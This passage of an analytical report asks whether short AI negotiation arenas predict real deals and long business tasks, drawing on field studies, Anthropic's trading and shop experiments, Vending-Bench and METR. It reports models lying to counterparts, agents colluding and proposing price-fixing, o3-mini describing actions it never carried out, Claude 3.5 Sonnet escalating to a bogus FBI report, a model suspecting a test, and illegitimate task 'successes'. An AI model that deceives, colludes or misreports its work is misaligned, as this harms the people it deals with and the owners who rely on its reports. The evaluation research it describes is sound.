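In matches between different models, the side that lied more tended to take a larger share of the pie, and the side with the better reputation score tended to take a smaller one. The two effects were nearly equal in size. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates went with about 1.9 more percentage points of the pie, and the same increase in the reputation gap went with about 1.8 fewer. The effects per unit are much further apart, at 3.2 points more for lying and 22.8 fewer for reputation, because reputation scores differ much less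 than lie rates do.

These effects are small and don't show that lying wins. Gemini 3 Pro's overall lie rate was about 40% and Grok 4's was about 11%. At 3.2 points per unit of lie rate, that gap would correspond to less than one percentage point of the pie. The direction of causation is also unclear for reputation, because a judge may mark a negotiator down for taking a large share.

The stronger models in this pool tended to have better reputations. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the highest reputation scores, at about 0.64 to 0.65, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. Grok 3 mini and ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest, in the mid-0.5s, and were also near the bottom of the multi-issue payoff ranking when they negotiated without planning. A negotiator can still gain a little within a match by behaving in ways that lower its reputation score.

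How often models lie also depends on the scenario. OpenAI's o4-mini had a lie rate of 6% when negotiating over several issues and 47% when negotiating over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models haggling over price have few arguments except claims nobody can check, such as a rival's quote or an urgent deadline. Outside the arena, a buyer might later learn from the rival that the quote never existed.

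These reputation scores are one reader's impression of a single conversation. In ordinary life, a reputation affects who will deal with someone and on what terms. In PieArena, later counterparts could not read a model's score and then demand better guarantees or refuse to negotiate.

### When is a smaller share worth more?

Suppose two parties can make deals worth 100 each time, and a negotiator who takes 50 keeps the other side willing to continue. After each deal, there is a chance p that another one comes up. The negotiator's expected total is:

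50 + 50p + 50p² + … = 50 / (1 − p)

Another negotiator takes 60, and the other side never comes back. If each even split has a probability p of leading to another, the expected total is 50 / (1 − p), which exceeds 60 when p is above one in six, or about 17%. If only one further deal were possible, its probability would have to exceed 20%, because 50 + 50p must be greater than 60.

The assumption that a 60% share always ends the relationship is probably too strong, given how weakly payoffs and feelings were linked among the 104 students. Let q be the chance that taking 60 drives the other side away. A negotiator who takes 60 every time can then expect:

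60 / (1 − p(1 − q))

The even split now wins only if p, the chance of a next deal, is above 1 / (1 + 5q), where q is the chance that taking a 60% share drives the counterpart away. That threshold is 50% if one counterpart in five leaves and 80% if one in twenty does. An arena that measured only share of the surplus would rank the tougher negotiator first in all of these cases.

Some real deals are one-off. Someone who sells a house before moving abroad will probably never deal with the buyer again, so the larger share is better for that seller. Payoff scoring suits such sales well. It may also suit a trader who can always find new counterparts, as long as they don't hear about the trader from the old ones.

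Even a one-off deal may need the other side's goodwill if there is work to do after signing. If a contractor resents the price a homeowner negotiated and cuts corners, the total value of the deal may shrink. Suppose it falls from 100 to 80. A homeowner with a 60% share then gets 48, less than the 50 they would have had from an even split of the original value. The larger share leaves the homeowner worse off whenever resentment destroys more than a sixth of the value. This matters much less for a used chair, which the buyer can inspect, pay for and take home.

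### How do people feel after bargaining with an AI?

The calculation depends on how often people refuse to deal again with an AI that has taken a large share, and there is little evidence on this. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2025 conference abstract whose title says that AI negotiators "make better impressions". It is based on negotiations among people and between people and AI. A commentary from the business school Católica Lisbon also says that AI seems better than humans at creating subjective value. If that holds up, an AI could sometimes take a larger share than a person could without driving the other side away.

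A tough AI negotiator can also affect how people behave towards others. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes research in which people briefly negotiated with hard-bargaining bots that didn't deceive them. Afterwards, they were more willing to have their own negotiating agents use deception. A tough negotiator may therefore also harm whoever these people deal with next, and neither a payoff score nor the counterpart's questionnaire would measure that harm.

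The 2009 study followed people for months after they negotiated job offers, but no published study appears to have done the same with people who bargained with an AI. A simpler test would offer people a second paid negotiation and let them choose between the same AI and an unfamiliar one. Their choices would show how often an AI drives people away by taking a large share of the surplus, and whether the models that take the most are also the ones people avoid.

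## What do AI negotiators and persuaders already at work show?

Companies already use AI to bargain with suppliers and chase late payments. Some of them therefore hold records that arena researchers lack, of real money, human counterparts and what happened after the deal. To check an arena against those records, a researcher would need four things from the company:

- a comparison group, such as similar suppliers who dealt with a human buyer or a different model
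- the result of every negotiation, including the failures
- what happened afterwards, for example whether the supplier delivered or the borrower paid
- an arena score for the same model

No deployed system appears to have published all the data needed to test whether arena scores predict real-world results. The test requires a comparison group, to measure how much of a saving the AI caused, and an arena score to compare with the field result. Testing whether models that rank higher in arenas also do better in deployment requires several models doing the same job.

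### Supplier deals at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth have signed standard terms, often without negotiating, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Paying buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would cost more than the better terms would bring in. Walmart therefore tried a chatbot from Pactum, whose cofounder Martin Rand drew inspiration from a Harvard negotiation course (Fortune, 2021).

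The chatbot in that pilot followed structured scripts based on training scenarios created by Walmart's buyers, unlike the language models in today's arenas. Suppliers worked through the scripts at their own pace. Walmart sometimes offered a supplier more sales or a wider product range in exchange for a lower price, so the talks could increase the total value of a deal as well as divide it.

ProcureCon, a conference for purchasing managers, repeats the published results for Walmart's chatbot. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got 35 more days to pay.

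Accounts of the pilot differ on two of these figures. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers and 89 took part, so a 64% deal rate could mean about 64 deals or 57. The 35 days may be the new average payment term rather than the extension. At 5% annual interest, paying 35 days later is worth about 0.5% of the bill, a third as much as the price saving. Extending the term from 30 days to 35 would be worth less than 0.1%.

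Small suppliers on standard terms are an easy test for a negotiator. If nobody has ever asked them for a discount, anyone's first request may get one. Many would also struggle to replace Walmart as a customer, which weakens their bargaining position. Walmart's own buyers also chose which suppliers to approach. A fairer test would be to send a random half of the suppliers a plain email asking for 1.5% off and have the chatbot negotiate with the rest. If the email did as well as the chatbot, the saving would reflect Walmart's size rather than the chatbot's bargaining.

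Later figures come mostly from Pactum, which sells the system. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's statement that Walmart negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%, and adds that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. Pactum now lists more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending. One of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Pactum also says 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, but the chatbot may be pleasant to deal with or may ask for too little. None of these figures shows what a human buyer would have got from the same suppliers.

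Less evidence is available on the other two companies, Maersk and Vodafone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes Maersk using AI to agree freight services, with a human expert approving each final agreement. The system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, an effect that most bargaining arenas can't measure. Vodafone used a similar partly automated system for maintenance and operations contracts and made "significant savings", but Revilla and Saenz give no amount. Walmart has gone furthest, letting AI settle restocking terms for some low-margin goods without human approval. A teaching case from Thunderbird, a business school, reports efficiency gains and cost savings in the Walmart and Maersk pilots, but also difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

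These cases show that suppliers will negotiate with a machine and sign the resulting deals, which a match between two models can't show. They don't test whether arena rankings hold in real deals, because the companies haven't published results for several models on similar deals, or arena scores for the systems they use. MIT Sloan mentions all three companies in announcing the results of its 180,000-negotiation competition, but the agents in that competition negotiated only with other agents. Vaccaro, who led the study, warns in the same announcement that different tactics work on AI agents than on people.

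### AI debt collectors

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer-lending company that uses both people and AI to call late payers. Their data include random assignment, a record of every call, and repayments for a year afterwards, which meets every requirement except the arena score.

The AI caller sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time, and gave a scripted answer in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. It could give information and warn of consequences, but its only concession was to extend the deadline from two hours to the end of the day.

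The randomised experiment covered 147,424 borrowers who had missed a payment for the second time. Half got calls only from people. The other half got calls from the AI on days two to five, and people took over on day six. The table shows how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, with later payments discounted at 24% a year.

| Days overdue | AI first, then people | People only | Gap in percentage points |
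|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

A company rule allowed a second comparison over a longer period. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay nearly always stayed with the AI, while people took over larger ones by day six. Borrowers just below and just above this cutoff are almost identical, so a jump in repayment there should reflect who called them. Using about a million small debts, Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI had collected 73% of the overdue amount after 30 days, compared with 82% above the cutoff. After a year, the figures were 83% and 88%. The early gaps probably understate the difference between AI and human callers, because the AI also made the first calls on most debts just above the cutoff.

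The AI did worse partly because fewer borrowers promised to pay. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers did so when the AI called, compared with 65% when a person called. Borrowers also broke more of their promises to the AI. Of those who promised the AI, 34% paid the same day, compared with 54% of those who promised a person, even though human callers also accepted promises to pay the next day.

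Human callers also phoned more often, 6.1 times on the second day compared with the AI's 4.8. But Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer wait between the AI's calls explains only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap. They suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The AI's conversations were also shorter, lasting 28 seconds compared with 47 for human callers, so it may have been worse at answering people. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the AI was both a machine and limited at conversation.

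An earlier field study suggests that an AI's success at persuasion depends on the task and on whether people are told it is an AI. As Choi and colleagues describe it, Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI disclosed at the start that it was a machine, its success rate fell by 80%. Accepting a good offer is easier than parting with money, so a single arena score is unlikely to predict how well an AI can persuade people to do each.

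The AI's calls also seem to have done lasting harm. Borrowers whom it called first missed their next monthly payment 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for those who had dealt only with people, and a gap of 1.3 points remained at the twelfth payment. A test that ended with the call would not have detected these differences. Borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, also repaid less at first but caught up within days. Those human callers were still much better than the AI, though, so a human caller as poor as the AI might have done as much harm.

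The company upgraded its AI five times and randomly divided borrowers between old and new versions while both were in use. A test of arena rankings needs a design close to this one, in which different systems do the same job with comparable people. By day five, the fourth version had collected three percentage points more than the first. When human collectors took over on day six, they collected less from the borrowers the better AI had called, and the overall difference was no longer statistically significant. The better version may mostly have gotten borrowers to pay sooner who would have soon paid a human collector anyway. An arena score that predicted repayment by day five could therefore fail to predict repayment by day six.

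The results contradict any general claim that AI persuades better than people, but not claims about current models, because the calls date from 2021 to 2023 and the caller was scripted. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude raised more than professional canvassers did, but it wrote freely by text to people who were giving away a small windfall. The two studies differ in so many conditions that neither result undermines the other.

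A company's use of an AI isn't evidence that the AI persuades well. Choi and colleagues found that on the smallest debts, the AI collected less than human callers but matched them after deducting their wages, so a lender could reasonably use it for those debts.

### Would a language model collect more?

Evidence on newer AI debt collectors is much weaker. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models in simulated talks and found that they conceded too much compared with human negotiators. The deployed script, by contrast, conceded almost nothing, so we can infer little from either study about the other. Researchers would have to test the simulated negotiators on real calls to learn whether the simulation predicts how they perform there.

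Parloa, which sells language-model callers, advertises 29.4% more payment commitments in *Debt collection*. These commitments are only promises, and Choi and colleagues' figures show how a caller could get more promises but fewer payments. Suppose human callers get promises from 50 borrowers in 100, and 54% of those pay the same day, which makes 27 payers. An AI with 29.4% more promises would have about 65, but if only 34% of those borrowers paid, it would have 22 payers, fewer than the human callers. Borrowers may keep more of their promises to a fluent language model than to a script, but we can't tell from a count of promises.

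AI can also improve repayment without talking to borrowers. In *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, a randomised experiment with 7,839 borrowers, either people or an algorithm decided whom to call, and the same human team made all the calls. Zhou (2024), a field experiment cited by Choi and colleagues, found that borrowers repaid more when an algorithm rather than human staff chose whom to call. A lender that introduced such an algorithm together with an AI caller could easily credit the caller with the whole improvement.

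Newer voice systems can do well in some jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found in a field experiment that job applicants interviewed by AI voice agents were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The study followed people well beyond the interview, as a good test of real-world performance should. But the AI's task was to collect information consistently, which takes different skills from getting someone to pay a bill.

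### Do stronger models get better terms?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model's strength matters when the goods are real. In December 2025, 69 employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again.

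Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The owners exchanged goods after only one run, an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between models therefore comes from trades that nobody carried out, though the owners didn't know which run was real when they rated the results.

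In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, since buyers and sellers were not matched at random.

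The owners apparently didn't notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

That last result could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer it before chance became an unlikely explanation. Still, owners clearly can't be relied on to spot a weak agent. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see the $65 sale a better agent would have made. If companies judge their negotiating agents by customer satisfaction, they could keep a poor one for a long time.

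Instructions mattered less than the model. Owners who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell significantly more items or pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. In MIT's competition, instructions made a clear difference, but every agent ran on the same model, so nobody could compare the effect of instructions with that of the model.

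Project Deal supports the claim that a much stronger model gets better terms than a much weaker one from the same company, but it can't show whether a leaderboard orders similar models correctly. Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh of 13 models in PieArena when only the price was at stake, yet it clearly beat Haiku in Project Deal, where the trading was mostly price haggling. The two results are compatible, because a model that ranks low among strong models can still be much better than a small one.

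Claude also represented both the buyer and the seller in every deal, so the market is still an arena, though one with real owners and goods. The results could be very different with human negotiators. In a separate trial, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Agents that buy and sell for consumers

Agents that act for ordinary shoppers are only now becoming available. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes two, Muse and Instinct, that can search, evaluate and "eventually transact" for their users. No field data appear to exist yet on whether such agents get people better prices.

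The best substitute is another staff experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would like. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents predicted their tastes. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its owner did.

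Of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but that level of accuracy seriously limits a negotiator. A model in an arena usually knows exactly what each outcome is worth, whereas an agent that misjudges its owner's preferences can bargain skilfully for the wrong book. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic concluded that the book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly.

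Anthropic also reran the book trades dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one. An arena would give them a lower score for this, though some owners might have approved because they were trading with colleagues.

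The same report says that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair outcome. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. If companies build rules on these questions into the agents they sell, the agents may bargain quite differently from the same models in an arena.

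## Do short matches predict success at long tasks?

A company's negotiating agent may deal with the same suppliers for months, but a PieArena bargain ends after six rounds. The match is too short for the agent to forget an earlier promise or find out that a cheap order arrived late. Its user doesn't change the goal partway through, and its counterpart has little time to learn which arguments work on it. If the agent makes a mistake, the match usually ends before anyone sees whether it can recover. Some newer tests cover longer tasks by having an agent run a simulated business and scoring it mainly on the money it makes over time. *AutoVend* (2026), a test set in a vending business with several sites, notes that a seller's choices affect its stock and cash long afterwards.

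### Compounding error and its flaw

A simple calculation suggests that long tasks should be much harder than short ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable would complete it 90% of the time. Over six steps, they would succeed 94% and 99% of the time, so a short match would barely separate them.

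Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the formula is wrong to assume that any mistake ruins the task. Suppose the agent that gets 99% of steps right repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the agent's chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes but repaired none would do equally well. The formula can also be too optimistic, because one false belief may cause a series of further errors.

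### A year of running a vending machine

The best-known tests of long business tasks come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents for safety. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The models had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula simulated the customers, cutting sales when a price rose above a reference level and adjusting them for the weather, month and day of the week.

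A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also did it once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
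| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. With so few runs, that difference could easily be luck. Still, someone who can't afford to go bankrupt might reasonably prefer o3-mini despite its lower average.

Most of the bad runs began when the agent assumed, on the morning of a delivery date the supplier had confirmed, that the goods had already arrived. When restocking failed, it could have waited a few hours. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded in one run that the business had collapsed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and escalated from 30-day legal notices to a one-second notice. In its worst run, o3-mini described its actions instead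 of carrying them out for about 1,300 messages.

Agents rarely recovered. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email, realized the goods had arrived, and started selling again. Neither version of the arithmetic fits these runs well, because the first mistake was trivial and the outcome depended almost entirely on what the agent did next.

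Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents stopped making sales because their memory filled up. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one.

### The results of 2026

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

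Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 (± $1,074), followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (± $1,181). Results for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 vary too much between runs to rank one above the other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, about four times the best model's score. Andon Labs calculated this figure without having a person play the full year.

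Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and often left its machine mostly empty. It was also worse at haggling, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

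Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs had it reason less before acting. At the highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much, so its working memory filled up sooner and the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful details each time. If so, long reasoning hurts performance in a year-long task in a way it wouldn't in a six-round bargain, where the whole conversation fits in memory. A model tuned to win short matches could therefore be badly set up for long ones.

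A model may also recognise the test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th at running a simulated vending-machine business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model recalled the demand formula from the Vending-Bench paper and believed a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. Nobody has shown that suspicion caused this caution, but if it did, the score is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a business it believed was real.

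### Machines in competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The table compares the models' results alone and in competition. The July arena figures come from TechFeed and the September ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Arena round | Model | Average balance alone | Balance in competition |
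|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol was clearly best in both tests and won three of the four September games. Two closer pairs of models changed order between the tests, and in the competitive one each pair was separated by a few hundred dollars or less. Only large differences between models seem to carry over from one version of this long task to the other. A short arena has much less in common with either version, so at best it would probably predict only large differences too.

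The competitive version also lets agents collude, but a model that colludes does not necessarily earn the most. TechFeed reports that in the July round, Claude Opus 5 colluded with rival agents and finished slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier set of five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and it still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

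### A real shop with real customers

When Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, employees asked for discounts, which Vending-Bench's customers can't do.

The first shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the successor to the model that had led the original Vending-Bench. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and its steepest loss came from the tungsten cubes. It also passed up easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind.

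Anthropic found that the model didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. As with Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery, nobody fully understands how it returned to normal.

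The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

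The model remained easy to trick. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which American law specifically forbids. An employee convinced it, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a member of staff had won the job. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated their own machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

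The shop's ordinary trade with human customers improved over roughly the period in which simulated scores rose, while resistance to tricks improved much less. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and staff were getting bored with pressing for deals, so the improvement can't be attributed to better models alone. The customers were also unusually hostile. People who are paid to find flaws in AI systems, or who want a good newspaper story, will try things that an ordinary office worker won't. The shop is therefore good evidence that a simulation without hagglers misses an important weakness, but it is a poor guide to how much an average shop would lose.

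It also can't test a ranking, because only a few Claude models ran the shop, one after another. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, comes closer. Three current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours they ran. One business sold printed funeral programmes at short notice and lost $503 on two sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). A model that spent nothing would have beaten it. The ranking mostly shows which model spent least, and 77 hours is probably too short for a new business to show much else.

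### Reputations in Avalon

The employees who tricked Claude learned over months what worked. Agents in hidden-role games usually can't learn this way because each game starts afresh. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let agents remember earlier games of Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage missions and a leader proposes who goes on each one. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on one another, which they could read in later games.

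When the same five agents played 50 games together, they developed reputations that influenced their decisions. The agents cited past games 105 times in their discussions. The two agents with the highest number of favourable descriptions after 20 games then got 46% more places on approved missions than the two with the lowest number.

That result may partly reflect a mistake by the agents, even though it looks like trust built up over time. The software drew the roles at random for each game, so a player's past loyalty didn't predict whether they were loyal now. The agents used words like "straightforward" almost only for players who had just had a loyal role. They called "Bob" "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was disloyal. Some of the favourable reputations may therefore reflect luck with early roles. By game 35, two of the agents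 were warning the others against relying on past games.

Memory also creates a risk that one-off matches don't have, because an agent can earn trust in earlier games and exploit it later, as people sometimes do in repeated dealings. Even within a single game, the saboteurs sometimes let early missions succeed to win trust. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort, and in 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. The sample is small, and because the same model played every seat, the study can't show whether memory would change which models win.

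### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

The most widely used measure of task length comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

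According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours, and an 80% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours.

These figures allow a rough check on compounding error. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, a model that completed 80% of 1.5-hour tasks would complete 0.8⁸, or 17%, of 12-hour tasks, but the estimate is 50%. The intervals are wide, but Metavert finds a similar gap between the two horizons across models, so success falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. This could be because models repair their mistakes, or because some tasks are harder for them than others of the same length. GPT-5's results on tasks of 1.5 to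 3 hours support the second explanation. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, a pattern that random slips at each step wouldn't produce.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. Newer models can presumably do longer tasks than these estimates show. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

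A 12-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can negotiate for 12 hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear success criteria that a computer can check. A person or model writing code can often run it and learn within seconds that something is wrong, while a negotiator who has offended a supplier may not find out for months, if ever. The other side in a negotiation can also study the negotiator's habits and exploit them, which doesn't happen when writing code. METR says that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

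METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because none depends on the others. By the same reasoning, PieArena's 25,000 transcripts record 25,000 short tasks. More matches would make the ranking more precise, but it still wouldn't measure performance on long tasks.

### Comparing the two rankings directly

None of the arenas or long tests described so far includes a correlation between short-match and long-task rankings for the same models. The rankings would probably agree to some extent, because haggling is part of running a vending machine, as the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 shows. The agreement could still be low, since a year's profit also depends on spotting fraud, keeping the machine full and staying on task when a delivery is late.

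To test whether short matches predict success at long tasks, researchers could run about 20 of the models that already have Vending-Bench 2 scores through a bargaining arena and compare the two rankings. They would not need to recruit any human participants.

The prices each model pays its suppliers may be more informative than its final balance, because other mistakes can erase a good negotiator's profit. If the models that haggle best in the arena also pay the least over a simulated year, short matches measure a skill that lasts. If they don't, the arena doesn't predict performance even on the part of the job most like it.

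## Do human game experts become better strategists outside their game?

The Game Arena team expects the abilities its models show in chess, poker and Werewolf to be useful in finance and disaster response. People have long hoped that human players' skills would carry over in a similar way, which is one reason schools teach chess. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practice at one task improves a similar one, from far transfer, in which it improves a task that has little in common with it. Learning to drive one car makes it easier to drive another, which is near transfer. Chess practice would have to produce far transfer to improve negotiation, and it is much less obvious that this happens.

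Research on expertise gives little reason to expect skill at a game to carry over to very different tasks. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that skill transfers between two tasks only to the extent that they share elements. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that experts store familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, in memory.

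According to Sala and Gobet (2017) in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a strong chess player knows tens of thousands of chunks (familiar patterns of pieces), which are useless outside chess. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), they cite evidence that skill transfers only partly even within a field, such as between chess players' usual openings and other openings, or between cardiology and neurology.

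### Chess lessons and school results

*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 24 studies that compared 2,788 young people who learned chess with 2,433 who didn't. The chess pupils did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, by 0.38 in mathematics and by 0.25 in literacy. The overall advantage would place an average chess pupil at about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group.

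In nearly all of these studies, however, the comparison group carried on as usual. Any new activity with a keen instructor can make children more motivated at school. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which does something else equally engaging, such as checkers. Only one of the chess studies had such a group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

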